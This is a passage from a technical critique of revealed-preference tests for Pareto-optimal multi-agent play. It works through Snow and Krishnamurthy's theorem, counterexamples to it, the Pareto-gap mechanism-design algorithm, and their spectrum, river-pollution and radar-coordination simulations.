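1. There are concave, continuous and locally non-satiated utility functions, one for each agent, such that the play in every observation maximizes the sum of expected utilities.
2. Each agent's own record satisfies a version of GARP. The strategy in observation s is revealed preferred to the one in t if gₛⁱ(μₜⁱ) ≤ gₛⁱ(μₛⁱ), and strictly so if the left side is smaller. No chain of these preferences may lead from s to t if the strategy in t is strictly revealed preferred to the one in s.
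3. For each agent i there are numbers uₜⁱ and positive numbers λₜⁱ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ ≤ λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(μₛⁱ).

These are the inequalities for nonlinear budgets from an earlier section, repeated for each agent. No inequality involves two agents, so the analyst can test each agent separately. Four agents and ten observations give 80 unknowns and 400 inequalities, which a linear program handles easily. If there is no solution, the Pareto gap (explained in the next section) measures how much slack is needed to satisfy the inequalities.

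The second and third conditions can give different results when an agent does not exhaust a constraint. Suppose the only observation has the constraint x + y ≤ 1 and the agent chooses (0.25, 0.25). The second condition holds because it compares strategies only with each other, and there is just one. The third fails because, with s = t, the inequality becomes 0 ≤ λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(μₜⁱ), and the right side is −0.5λₜⁱ. The two conditions are equivalent only for agents who always exhaust their constraints.

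### What the theorem combines

Snow and Krishnamurthy present their result as a combination of two earlier ones. Forges and Minelli studied a single decision-maker with nonlinear budgets. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2011), in *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behaviour*, studied several people who shared a linear budget.

Clara and Dan shared their money, so they could always spend a little less on one of them and a little more on the other. Their division was optimal only if the Pareto weights offset the difference in what money was worth to each of them, and the weights often had to change between observations. When each agent has a separate constraint, no agent can transfer unused capacity to another. Their multipliers then don't have to match, so an unweighted sum is enough.

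*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a theorem that, under a shared linear budget, weights that stay the same in every observation exist whenever each member's consumption satisfies the Afriat inequalities. Clara and Dan are a counterexample if she eats all the apples and he eats all the bread. Each of them satisfies the inequalities, but their total purchases violate GARP, which is impossible if the weights are fixed and utilities increase with consumption. The theorem needs weights that can vary, as in the earlier work on households.

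### From a social optimum to the inequalities

To prove that the first condition implies the third, Snow and Krishnamurthy begin by replacing the mixed strategies with fixed actions. Because utility is continuous, some combination of actions in each observation gives the same total utility as the mixed strategies give on average. No feasible combination gives more, since playing it would then have been better than randomizing. If total utility rises with every agent's actions, each agent's part of this combination must lie on the frontier.

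At such an optimum, the marginal effect of a quantity on total utility equals a multiplier times the slope of the constraint, just as a single consumer's marginal utility equals a multiplier times the price. But the inequalities are about each agent's utility, not the total, so the proof sets λₜⁱ large enough that no quantity, whoever chooses it, has a marginal effect on agent i's utility greater than λₜⁱ times the slope of the constraint on that quantity. The proof then uses the tangent, as for a single consumer, to show that λₜⁱ times the slopes also limits how much agent i's utility can change between observations.

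This step works for quantities that rise but not for those that fall. Suppose one more unit of some quantity would add 1 to an agent's utility, and the proof replaces this 1 with an upper bound of 3. If the quantity rises by one unit, the agent gains at most 1, which is below 3. If it falls by one unit, the tangent implies only that the agent loses at least 1, but the proof requires a loss of at least 3.

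The rest of the proof uses the restriction on the constraints twice. It first turns the inequality, which involves the whole group's actions, into a statement about each agent alone. This step assumes that if one agent's action in another observation would have left some of the current constraint unused, the same is true of every other agent. The theorem of Forges and Minelli then gives the numbers for each agent. Finally, the proof replaces the fixed actions with the original mixed strategies, which requires the constraint function from one observation to have the same value everywhere on the frontier from another.

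Despite the gap in the middle of the proof, the theorem holds for the constraints that Snow and Krishnamurthy have in mind. A much shorter proof works for those constraints, but it also shows that the inequalities require little.

### From the inequalities to a social optimum

The other direction is constructive. Given a solution of the inequalities, let

Uⁱ(x) = the smallest of uₜⁱ + λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(x) over all observations t,

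where x is agent i's own action. As with one consumer, this function equals uₜⁱ at an action chosen in observation t and is no higher at any other action that was feasible then. Adding up over the agents, no feasible combination of actions gives a higher total than the observed one.

Each of these utility functions depends only on the agent's own action. The theorem allows externalities, but its proof shows that any record that passes the test can be explained without them. If no agent affects any other, separate decisions are automatically good for the group. A pass therefore can't show that the agents have solved a cooperation problem, because the record is always consistent with there having been no such problem.

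This direction also needs the restriction on the constraints if agents randomize. Suppose an agent who cares only about their own action tosses a coin between (1, 2) and (5, 0) under the constraint x + 2y ≤ 5, and between (2, 1) and (0, 5) under 2x + y ≤ 5. Each strategy would exceed the other constraint by 2 on average, so the inequalities have a solution. But the agent sometimes chose (1, 2) when (2, 1) would have left capacity unused, and sometimes chose (2, 1) when (1, 2) would have, so no locally non-satiated utility function over the agent's own actions explains both strategies. The inequalities miss this contradiction because they use averages, and each coin toss includes an action that far exceeds the other constraint.

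### A social optimum that fails the inequalities

Even without randomization, the theorem would be false for arbitrary constraints. Suppose agent 1 chooses x and y, agent 2 chooses z, and their utilities are

Agent 1's utility = min(x − 1, y − 3 + z)

Agent 2's utility = z

Agent 1 wants x and y in balance. Agent 2 supplies z, a perfect substitute for y, so agent 1 needs less y when agent 2 supplies more z. Both functions are concave, and the constraints in the two observations are linear.

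| | Agent 1's constraint | Agent 2's constraint | Socially optimal (x, y) | Socially optimal z | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | x + 2y ≤ 5 | z ≤ 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Observation 2 | 2x + y ≤ 5 | z ≤ 3 | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 |

More z never lowers either agent's utility, so z should be as large as possible. In observation 1, this makes agent 1's utility min(x − 1, y − 2). It is highest where the two terms are equal, which happens on the frontier only at (1, 2). In observation 2, the utility becomes min(x − 1, y), and the same reasoning gives (2, 1).

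The group's choices are socially optimal in both observations. But agent 1's choices are the two-observation data set, which violates GARP, so the inequalities for agent 1 have no solution. An analyst who relied on them would wrongly reject social optimality.

These choices are also a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by changing only its own choice. The example doesn't depend on agent 1 being indifferent to extra x or y when the two are out of balance. Adding a small multiple of x + y + z to both utilities makes them strictly increasing in x, y and z and leaves the optimal choices unchanged.

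Agent 1 seems inconsistent only because the analyst looks at x and y alone. The change in z altered agent 1's ranking of x and y, just as Ben's purchases could alter Ana's tastes in the previous section. When externalities are possible, a group can be at its social optimum even if one member's own choices violate GARP.

### Constraints that are shifted copies

Assumption 1(b) rules out this example. For each agent, it requires a direction β in which the frontier can move without ever cutting across the constraint function's level sets. A level set is the set of all actions at which the function has the same value. For the constraint x + y ≤ 1, the level sets are the lines on which x + y is constant. Moving the frontier in any direction gives one of these lines, so the assumption holds.

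As worded, the assumption applies to each constraint function separately. Every linear constraint satisfies it, including those in the example above, so it doesn't exclude the counterexample. The proof requires the stronger assumption that each observation's frontier lies within a single level set of every other observation's constraint function. The lines x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 fail this requirement because they cross.

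Snow and Krishnamurthy also give a recipe for designing constraints, and it does have the stronger property. The analyst starts with one suitable base function for each agent and draws a random number zₜ for each observation. The agent's constraint function in observation t is the base function shifted by zₜ in the direction β, so all of an agent's frontiers are copies of one curve. Every agent has the same zₜ, so if β points towards larger quantities for every agent, all their constraints loosen and tighten together, as the proof also requires.

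The frontiers can be straight even when the constraint function is not linear. In one example, Snow and Krishnamurthy apply the logarithm of twice the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the sum of the quantities. The result depends only on the sum, so its frontiers are parallel straight lines and the constraint is equivalent to an ordinary linear budget.

The recipe does permit frontiers that bend. For example, the constraints

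min{x + 2y, 2x + y} ≤ 3 and min{x + 2y, 2x + y} ≤ 6

have kinked frontiers, and adding 1 to both quantities turns the first frontier into part of the second. These constraint functions are concave, so the utility functions built from them are concave too, as they were for quantity discounts.

A concave constraint function does not generally make the feasible set convex, though. Under the first constraint, (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both feasible, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives 4.5 and is infeasible. Elsewhere in the paper, Snow and Krishnamurthy use convex feasible sets to guarantee that a Nash equilibrium exists without randomization. Concave constraint functions don't provide that guarantee unless the frontiers are straight. Continuous utilities and closed, bounded sets of actions still guarantee an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

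### Why any play on the frontier passes

Shifted frontiers never cross, so an agent's feasible sets are nested and no cycle can form. A consumer's budgets are nested in the same way when spending rises and prices stay fixed.

Suppose an agent's constraints are x + y ≤ 1 in the first observation and x + y ≤ 2 in the second. Whatever the agent does, as long as it exhausts both constraints, the inequalities reduce to

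u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂.

The numbers u = (1, 2) and λ = (1, 1) solve them. The formula then gives the utility function x + y, which makes the agent indifferent between all the actions on each frontier. The solution and the utility function would be the same whichever points on the frontiers the agent chose, even at random. For example, the agent might have chosen (1, 0) and then (0, 2), or (0.5, 0.5) and then (2, 0).

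The same argument works for curved frontiers. We can set each action's utility equal to the distance the base frontier must move, in the direction β, to reach it. All actions on one frontier then have equal utility, and every action inside has less. This function is also concave. For example, if one action lies on the frontier shifted by 2 and another on the frontier shifted by 4, the point halfway between them lies on or beyond the frontier shifted by 3, because the constraint function is concave. Its utility is therefore at least the average of theirs.

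If every agent has a utility function like this, any play that exhausts all the constraints maximizes the sum of utilities. This is the short proof mentioned earlier, which avoids the faulty step and confirms the theorem for shifted constraints, provided that total utility rises with everyone's actions. But it also means the inequalities can't reject any play on the frontier, even if the agents' real situation is far from ideal.

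Suppose Ana and Ben each have one free hour in the first week and two in the second, and can divide the time between their own vegetables and a path they both use. An hour on the vegetables adds 3 to the utility of the person who does the work. An hour on the path adds 2 to each person's utility.

| | Each person's utility if both work on their vegetables | Each person's utility if both work on the path |
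|---|---|---|
| First week, one hour each | 3 | 4 |
| Second week, two hours each | 6 | 8 |

Acting alone, each prefers vegetables, since 3 is more than 2. In the Nash equilibrium nobody works on the path, although both would be better off if they spent all their time on it. Their constraints are exactly x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 2, where x is time on vegetables and y is time on the path. The equilibrium passes the test with the numbers above, as do the social optimum and any other allocation that uses all the time, including one chosen at random.

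Adding observations doesn't make the test stricter as long as the frontiers are shifted copies of one another. A thousand weeks with different amounts of free time would produce a thousand nested constraints, and every way of filling the hours would still pass. Adding agents doesn't help either, because the inequalities apply to each agent separately.

The problem arises without any special design if each agent chooses only one quantity, such as a transmitter's power level, because each constraint is then a cap on that quantity, and caps can't cross. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* excludes the single-good case from its statement of Afriat's theorem because any increasing utility function would fit.

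### What remains testable

With shifted constraints, the inequalities still test whether agents exhaust their constraints. For s = t, they require gₜⁱ(μₜⁱ) ≥ 0. Every feasible action gives zero or less, so this average can be zero only if the agent plays on the frontier with probability one. If Ana rests for ten minutes of her free hour, her record fails the test. It fails even if she rests only one week in ten, provided the analyst sees the whole distribution.

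A group can leave capacity unused even at a social optimum. In the garden from the first section, the social optimum is two hours of work each. If neither person can work more than three hours, each leaves an hour unused at the optimum, so the inequalities fail. The utility functions are concave and continuous, and they are locally non-satiated because each person always benefits from a little more work by the other. They therefore meet every requirement in the theorem's first condition, but the third condition is false.

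The reason is that local non-satiation does not carry over from individuals to their sum. Ana and Ben each always want the other to work more, but their total utility falls if either works more than two hours. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that total utility increases with every action, which the theorem should also state as a requirement. That assumption is reasonable for goods that people like to consume, but much less so for work, pollution or transmission power, where the group often needs to use less than the maximum.

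### What crossing constraints would restore

An analyst who assumes there are no externalities doesn't need shifted constraints. If each agent's utility depends only on its own action, the sum of utilities is highest exactly when every agent maximizes its own utility. If the agents don't randomize, the theorem of Forges and Minelli then applies to each of them, whatever the shapes of their constraints. If they do, the analyst can check every action they sometimes take instead of their average actions.

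This test would have some power if the constraints crossed. An agent choosing at random from the budgets in the two-observation data set had a 1/9 chance of violating GARP. If ten agents each face these budgets and choose randomly and independently, the probability that at least one violates GARP is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%, whereas with shifted constraints it would be zero.

But a failure would show only that some agent was not maximizing a stable utility function. Without externalities, agents with separate constraints can't help or harm each other, so consistent individual choices are already socially optimal. The test regains the power to detect individual inconsistency, but it can't detect the kind of inefficiency that kept Ana and Ben from working on the path, which came from an externality.

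If the analyst keeps externalities and the constraints are linear, there is another way to use crossing frontiers. The sum of the agents' utilities is a single function of everyone's actions, so the analyst can test the group as a whole. For agents who don't randomize, the test looks for one number uₜ per observation, and a positive multiplier λₜⁱ for each agent, such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ Σᵢ λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(xₛⁱ)

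for every pair of observations. If total utility is concave and increasing, a social optimum always satisfies these inequalities. Conversely, any solution gives a concave function of everyone's actions that the observed play maximizes, and the analyst can assign each agent an equal share of it as their utility.

The example in which agent 1 violated GARP passes this test. The sums of utilities in the two observations were 1 and 4. With these as u₁ and u₂, the inequalities hold when the multipliers are 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2 in observation 1, and 1 for both agents in observation 2. In observation 1, agent 1 could have taken its action from observation 2 with capacity to spare, but agent 2 could not have supplied z = 3, so the group's choices reveal no contradiction.

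The joint test uses the same inequalities as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* does for a Nash equilibrium of a game with a concave potential, so it also rejects the record from the previous section in which Ana and Ben both made the choices in the two-observation data set. Any record that passes therefore fits both a social optimum and an equilibrium of such a game, though in the garden example the social optimum was two hours of work each and the equilibrium was one hour each.

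## Using the test to adjust the rules of a game

In mechanism design, a designer sets the rules of a game so that players who pursue their own interests produce a good outcome. A regulator might set the price of radio spectrum for firms whose signals interfere with one another. The standard methods require the designer to know the players' utilities or to ask for them. Snow and Krishnamurthy propose a way to adjust the rules by observing only how the players act.

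The rules, or mechanism, depend on a list of parameters φ, such as a basic price and a surcharge for congestion. Under each φ, the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The designer wants that equilibrium to be socially optimal, so the natural quantity to reduce is

welfare loss = highest possible sum of utilities − sum of utilities in equilibrium.

A designer who doesn't know the utilities can't calculate this. Snow and Krishnamurthy replace it with a measure of how far the play is from satisfying the inequalities in the previous section.

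### The Pareto gap

For a given φ, the designer imposes T different constraints on each agent and observes the strategies μ. The Pareto gap L(φ) is the smallest r ≥ 0 for which there are numbers uₜⁱ and positive numbers λₜⁱ such that

uₛⁱ − uₜⁱ − λₜⁱ gₜⁱ(μₛⁱ) ≤ λₜⁱ r

for every agent i and every pair of observations s and t. If r = 0 is enough, the original inequalities have a solution. All the agents share one r, so the gap depends on whichever agent needs the most slack.

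Suppose an agent makes the choices in the two-observation data set. In each observation, the other choice would have left 1 of the 5 units of capacity unused, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(r − 1) and u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(r − 1). Adding them gives r ≥ 1, and r = 1 works with equal utilities. The gap is therefore 1, a fifth of the capacity, which matches the CCEI of 0.8.

Without the multiplier on the right-hand side, the designer could make the slack as small as desired by shrinking all the utilities and multipliers together, and every record would appear to have a gap of zero. *Adaptive Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, an earlier version of the paper, left the multiplier out. Including it makes the problem nonlinear, because r and λₜⁱ are both unknown. But the inequalities are linear once r is fixed, so a computer can find the gap by trying different values of r, much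 as it finds the CCEI.

Snow and Krishnamurthy relate the gap to a relaxed form of GARP from Hjertstrand's *A Simple Method to Account for Measurement Errors in Revealed Preference Tests* (2013). In this version, a choice is revealed preferred to another only if the other would have left at least a fixed amount F unused. If the agents exhaust their constraints, the gap is the smallest F that removes all contradictions. F is an amount, whereas the CCEI is a proportion, so the gap depends on the units. If one agent's constraint is in minutes and another's is in hours, ten unused minutes count for more than five unused hours.

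### What the gap measures

The gap has a simple interpretation when an agent's constraints are linear and differ only by a shift, as in the previous section. These constraints have the form h(x) ≤ zₜ, where only the limit zₜ changes between observations. Let mₜ be the average of h under the agent's strategy in observation t. The agent's expected shortfall is zₜ − mₜ, the average capacity it leaves unused.

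The gap can't be smaller than any expected shortfall. For s = t, the utilities cancel and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ λₜ(mₜ − zₜ + r), which requires r ≥ zₜ − mₜ. It doesn't need to be larger than the largest one either. If uₜ = mₜ and λₜ = 1, the inequality for any pair of observations becomes

mₛ − mₜ ≤ mₛ − zₜ + r,

which again reduces to r ≥ zₜ − mₜ. The gap is therefore exactly the largest expected shortfall of any agent in any observation.

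Suppose Ana has one free hour in the first week and two in the second. On average she works for 50 minutes in the first week and 105 in the second, while Ben uses all his time. Her shortfalls are 10 and 15 minutes, so the gap is 15 minutes. The gap doesn't depend on how Ana and Ben divide their work between their own vegetables and the path they share. To reduce it, a designer has to get Ana to work longer, even if the extra work helps no one.

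### Searching for better rules

The designer has no formula for how the gap responds to φ, so the algorithm estimates the response by experiment. Before starting, it draws T sets of constraints to use throughout. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Toss a coin for each parameter to choose a direction, +1 or −1. Call the list of directions Δ.
2. Try two versions of the rules, φ + cΔ and φ − cΔ, where c is a small number.
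3. Under each version, impose the T sets of constraints and observe the equilibrium play.
4. Compute the two gaps, r₁ and r₂, and estimate the slope for each parameter j as (r₁ − r₂)/(2cΔⱼ).
5. Move each parameter against its estimated slope, add a little random noise, and bring φ back into the permitted range if it has left it.

For example, suppose a regulator's two price parameters are 0.4 and 0.6, c is 0.1, and the coin tosses give +1 and −1. The regulator tries (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) and finds gaps of 0.30 and 0.20. The estimated slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. If the regulator moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its slope, by a tenth of the slope's size, the new parameters are 0.35 and 0.65 before any noise is added.

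The method is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). *Global Convergence and Acceleration for Single Observation Gradient Free Optimization* (Lauand and Meyn, 2025) describes it as Spall's simplification of an approach by Kiefer and Wolfowitz. Each iteration needs only two gaps, however many parameters there are, whereas varying seven parameters one at a time, in both directions, would require fourteen. Keeping the number of gaps low matters because, to measure each one, the designer has to put the rules into force and watch people play. With ten sets of constraints, one iteration already requires twenty equilibria.

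The noise stops the search from settling on rules that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. In *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, Maryak and Chin (2004) give conditions under which SPSA with added noise converges to a global optimum. They also show that, under different conditions, the random directions supply enough noise by themselves. The step sizes, the perturbations and the noise shrink during the search.

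### The convergence guarantee

In their second theorem, Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that as the number of iterations and the number of observed plays both grow without limit, the probability that φ is more than any chosen distance from the set of parameters with the smallest gap tends to zero. They conclude that the algorithm finds rules that make equilibrium play socially optimal if the smallest gap is zero, and that no such rules exist if it is positive.

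The theorem assumes that each agent's utility is smooth, and concave and increasing in the agent's own action. Because utility is increasing, every constraint binds in equilibrium. If the constraints are also shifted copies of one another, as the algorithm specifies, the gap is zero under any rules. Every φ therefore minimizes the gap, so the theorem is true but gives the designer no reason to choose one set of rules over another.

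The algorithm can reduce the gap only if agents sometimes stop short of their limits. Even then, the proof may not apply, because it requires the gap to be three times differentiable in φ. The gap is the largest of the agents' shortfalls, so it can have a kink where one agent's shortfall overtakes another's. For example, if one agent's shortfall is φ and another's is 1 − φ, the gap is smallest at φ = 0.5, where it has a kink. The algorithm may still work well in such cases, but the proof doesn't cover them.

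The guarantee also requires play to depend only on the current rules. A firm that understood the algorithm might change its behaviour now to influence the price later. Snow and Krishnamurthy exclude this possibility and leave it for future work.

### Working from samples

A designer usually sees a limited number of plays and not the full mixed strategy. Suppose there are n agents and the designer observes N independent plays under each constraint. Let R be the range of the constraint functions' values. If the gap calculated from these samples is c, the true gap is at most c + ε with probability at least

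[1 − 2 exp(−2ε²N/R²)]^(nT²).

This is a practical reading of Snow and Krishnamurthy's bound, which they state in terms of the average sample gap. The exponent is large because the samples must be accurate for every agent and every pair of observations. With four agents, ten constraints, a range of 1 and a margin ε of 0.1, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 96% with 500 plays, but only 14% with 300. At 500 plays per equilibrium, each iteration of the algorithm would take 10,000 plays.

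In the other approach, distributionally robust optimization, the designer finds utilities and multipliers that keep the average slack small even for the worst set of strategies within a certain distance of the samples. This is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the actions in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For example, an even split between actions 1 and 3 is a distance of 0.5 from an even split between 1 and 4.

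If the true strategies lie within the chosen distance, the true gap can't exceed the worst-case gap. But the designer doesn't know how far away the true strategies are, and Snow and Krishnamurthy leave the choice of distance to future work. The rules with the smallest worst-case gap also don't necessarily have the smallest true gap.

Finding the worst case means satisfying infinitely many conditions, one for each possible set of actions. The algorithm starts with a few of these conditions and solves the problem. It then adds the conditions that its solution violates most and repeats until no violation exceeds a tolerance. Snow and Krishnamurthy tested it on three agents with two goods and five observations each, using distances of 0.001, 1 and 10 and averaging over 200 runs. With a tolerance of 0.1, it finished within 8 iterations on average. The theoretical limit for a problem of this size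 is on the order of 11³² (about 2 × 10³³) iterations, so it is of little use for estimating the actual running time.

### A zero gap at the worst outcome

None of these results shows that a zero gap means a social optimum for the agents' own utilities. Suppose two workshops share a yard. Each hour that a workshop runs its machines earns it 1, and the noise costs the other workshop 2. If the workshops run for a₁ and a₂ hours, their utilities are

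First workshop's utility = a₁ − 2a₂

Second workshop's utility = a₂ − 2a₁

The law limits each workshop to one hour on some days and two hours on others. Each workshop gains by running longer, whatever its neighbour does, so both always run for as long as the law allows. Each gets a utility of −1 on one-hour days and −2 on two-hour days. Both would be better off if neither ran, because each would then get 0.

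The gap is zero because both workshops reach their limits. But their utilities sum to −(a₁ + a₂), so the equilibrium has the lowest total utility of any combination the law permits. The example also meets the convergence theorem's assumptions about utilities, because each workshop's utility is increasing, concave and smooth in its own hours.

Now suppose the designer can tax each hour of running time.

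| Tax per hour | Hours each workshop runs | Pareto gap | Each workshop's utility on short and long days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 and −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 0 | −1.5 and −3 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 and 0 |

A tax above 1 makes running the machines unprofitable, so the workshops reach their social optimum. But they then leave their limits unused, so the gap rises to 2. If the algorithm starts with a tax of 1 and compares 1.5 with 0.5, it will lower the tax and bring back the noise. If the designer could only choose taxes between 1.2 and 2, the gap would always be 2. The algorithm would then report that no tax makes the equilibrium socially optimal, even though all of them do.

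Taxes above 1 violate the assumption that each workshop always wants to run longer. But without such violations the gap would always be zero, so the designer would have nothing to adjust.

### The spectrum market

Snow and Krishnamurthy's first simulation has four firms that choose how much power to transmit with. The utility of firm i is

vᵢ log(1 + aᵢ/(noise + interference)) − (φ⁰ + φ¹ × total power) aᵢ,

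where aᵢ is its power and vᵢ is the value it places on throughput. The second part is what the firm pays. The regulator controls φ⁰ and φ¹ but sees neither the values nor the utilities. The simulation draws the values at random around 0.8 and the strength of interference between firms from 0 to 0.3. It uses ten sets of constraints and 25 possible power levels.

Over 1,000 iterations, involving 20,000 equilibria, the gap fell steadily and the sum of the firms' utilities rose. The algorithm never used those utilities, so this is evidence that welfare can improve as the gap shrinks.

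The set-up differs from the theory in several ways. The firms follow a logit rule instead of playing an exact Nash equilibrium, so they choose better power levels more often but occasionally choose worse ones. They choose from discrete levels rather than a continuous range. The constraint functions have a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so they are neither concave nor increasing everywhere. The firms' utilities can fall as they use more power, because they pay for it. The update formula also omits the added noise.

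Some of these departures make the gap positive. The logit rule gives every power level some probability, so as long as the firms respect their limits, they use less power on average than the limits allow, and the gap can't reach zero. The gap shrinks as the firms move towards full power.

A fall in the price of spectrum would explain both results. Cheaper spectrum encourages firms to transmit more, which reduces the gap. It also raises the measured welfare directly, because the sum subtracts the firms' payments but doesn't add the regulator's revenue. If the price fell by 0.1 and a firm didn't change its power, its utility would still rise by 0.1 for each unit of power. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the algorithm found a good balance between throughput and interference.

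### The polluted river

The second simulation uses three firms along a river. Firm i chooses an output xᵢ, which also causes pollution, and earns a profit of

[d₁ − d₂√(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢxᵢ] xᵢ.

Higher total output lowers the price for everyone. A local authority limits a weighted sum of the firms' pollution to 100 at each of two monitoring stations. It can adjust d₂ and each firm's two cost parameters, seven parameters in all, between 0 and 1. It creates ten sets of constraints by drawing the firms' emission rates at random.

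Snow and Krishnamurthy computed the equilibria with *NIRA-3*, software from Krawczyk and Zuccollo (2006). They ran the algorithm 200 times from random starting points, and the gap reached zero in fewer than 30 iterations every time. In the earlier version, which used a different profit formula and left the multiplier out of the gap, they reported a single run that took 59 iterations.

The river example fits the theory less well than the spectrum market does. The theorem requires each agent to have its own constraint, but the firms share these limits, so what one firm may emit depends on the others. The random emission rates also change the slopes of the constraints, so the constraints aren't shifted copies of one another. Snow and Krishnamurthy claim only that the example satisfies the assumptions of the convergence theorem. But one of those assumptions is that a firm's profit always rises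 with its own output, which fails here because costs and falling prices eventually make further output unprofitable.

A zero gap still implies that the firms exhaust the constraint by polluting up to the legal limit at one or more stations. The algorithm has therefore found costs and demand conditions under which the firms use their whole pollution allowance, but doing so need not maximize even their joint profit.

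For example, let d₁ = 15 and d₂ = 1, set the other costs to zero, and suppose the three firms pollute equally per unit of output. If the limit allows a total output of 144, each firm produces 48. One more unit would add 1 to that firm's profit, so only the limit keeps the firms from producing more. Each unit earns 15 − √144 = 3, for a joint profit of 432. If they cut total output to 100, each unit would earn 5 and their joint profit would be 500. The same problem arises whenever the limit on total output is between 100 and 165, so the gap would stay at zero across many observations while the firms produced more than the amount that maximizes their joint profit.

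Snow and Krishnamurthy also show that participation can be worthwhile for every agent if each has an action that guarantees a fixed utility. The river example meets this condition, since a firm that produces nothing earns nothing whatever the others do. But this guarantee protects firms only from losses. Each firm earns 144 in the example but could earn about 167 if all three produced less.

### The case for using the gap anyway

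Snow and Krishnamurthy's test checks only whether some utilities would make the observed play socially optimal. By that standard, a zero gap for the two workshops is correct, because their choices also fit a pair of workshops that benefit from running their machines and aren't affected by each other's noise. For that pair, running the machines as long as possible is ideal.

A designer with only these records can't do better by analysing them differently, because each workshop chooses only its own hours, and those choices don't reveal how much its neighbour's noise bothers it. Reducing the gap is a sensible aim where agents don't harm one another and always benefit from using more of their capacity, since unused capacity is then a loss.

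The spectrum simulation is the best evidence that the gap can be useful beyond these cases, because the firms interfered with one another and their actual utilities still rose. It doesn't justify Snow and Krishnamurthy's stronger conclusion from the convergence theorem, that rules with a zero gap make every equilibrium socially optimal in the game itself. The workshops are a counterexample. The simulated interference was also fairly mild. A harder trial would use interference strong enough that the firms ought to transmit well below their limits, and would include the regulator's revenue in welfare.

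## What a verdict on Pareto optimality establishes

Two workshops that harmed each other could still have a Pareto gap of zero, because their choices never revealed the harm. Passing the test can also be uninformative for a group that shares a budget and consumes only private goods, because its members can reach an efficient outcome while each looks after only their own interests.

### Efficiency without cooperation

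Suppose Eva and Finn have never met but shop at the same market on Monday and Tuesday. Each has 5 to spend per day. We write each bundle as (apples, loaves).

| | Prices | Eva buys | Finn buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) | (2, 1.5) | (0, 2.5) | (2, 4) |
| Tuesday | (2, 1) | (2.5, 0) | (1.5, 2) | (4, 2) |

Eva and Finn are each consistent. Eva prefers her Monday bundle and Finn prefers his Tuesday bundle, but each bundle would have cost 5.50 on the other day, more than its buyer could afford. Their combined purchases, however, are the same as those in the first section, which no single consumer with stable preferences could have made. An analyst who mistook Eva and Finn for a couple would find that their combined purchases violate GARP but pass the test for an efficient group, and might conclude that they had bargained.

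Their purchases are efficient. Suppose that on Monday some other set of purchases costing 10 or less would have made Eva better off and Finn no worse off. Eva's new bundle must cost more than 5, since otherwise she would have bought it. Finn's must cost at least 5, since otherwise he could have bought it, spent the change, and been better off than he was with his actual purchase. Together the two bundles cost more than 10, which is a contradiction.

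This is the argument behind the first welfare theorem, according to which people who trade at common prices reach a Pareto optimal outcome. The argument assumes that each person cares only about their own consumption. It fails for shared heating, because people who pay separately buy too little of it. A test that includes public goods can therefore sometimes distinguish cooperation from separate decisions.

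Testing the stricter hypothesis that a couple has fixed Pareto weights can also help. The total purchases of such a couple always satisfy GARP. Eva and Finn's total purchases violate it, so they can't be such a couple, but other strangers could pass even this test.

### Detecting coordination among radars

Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, apply the household test for an aircraft operator who wants to know whether the several radars tracking the aircraft are working together. Snow and colleagues count the radars as coordinating if they divide their power in a Pareto optimal way.

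The aircraft's manoeuvres take the place of prices. In the example, two numbers describe how unpredictably the aircraft moves, and each radar chooses two numbers for the precision of its measurements. A radar's power use is the sum of each precision multiplied by the matching manoeuvre number, and the network has a limit on total power use. The operator measures the network's combined output with a receiver that picks up signals from all directions. The operator also measures part of each radar's own output with a narrow-beam receiver, and this part serves as an assignable quantity. The operator then runs the mixed-integer program for households, with the radars as the members.

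Snow and colleagues simulated three radars over ten periods. Each radar had two precisions, b₁ and b₂, and the three radars' utilities were b₁b₂, b₁ + b₂ and √b₁ × b₂. The radars maximized a weighted sum of these utilities, and the data passed the test for Pareto optimality. The researchers then generated 100 data sets in which every radar's output was random. Five passed, which the researchers describe as a 5% rate of mistaking independent radars for coordinating ones.

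That figure applies only to radars that behave randomly. If each radar instead has a fixed third of the power and maximizes its own utility, ignoring the others, then each satisfies GARP. The network therefore passes the test every time, which is an error rate of 100%.

More data wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a central controller maximizes

3 log(b₁b₂) + 6 log(b₁ + b₂) + 4 log(√b₁ × b₂),

where each term uses the precisions of a different radar. Taking logarithms doesn't change how any radar ranks its options. Doubling a radar's power multiplies the three original utilities by 4, 2 and 2√2 respectively, and the weights exactly offset these differences, so the controller always gives each radar a third of the power. The radars then behave exactly as they would with fixed thirds and no controller. Even an operator who saw every emission for years could not tell the two arrangements apart.

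Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, consider an operator who can observe each radar's whole output. The test then becomes a separate set of Afriat inequalities for each radar, so it provides no information about how the radars interact.

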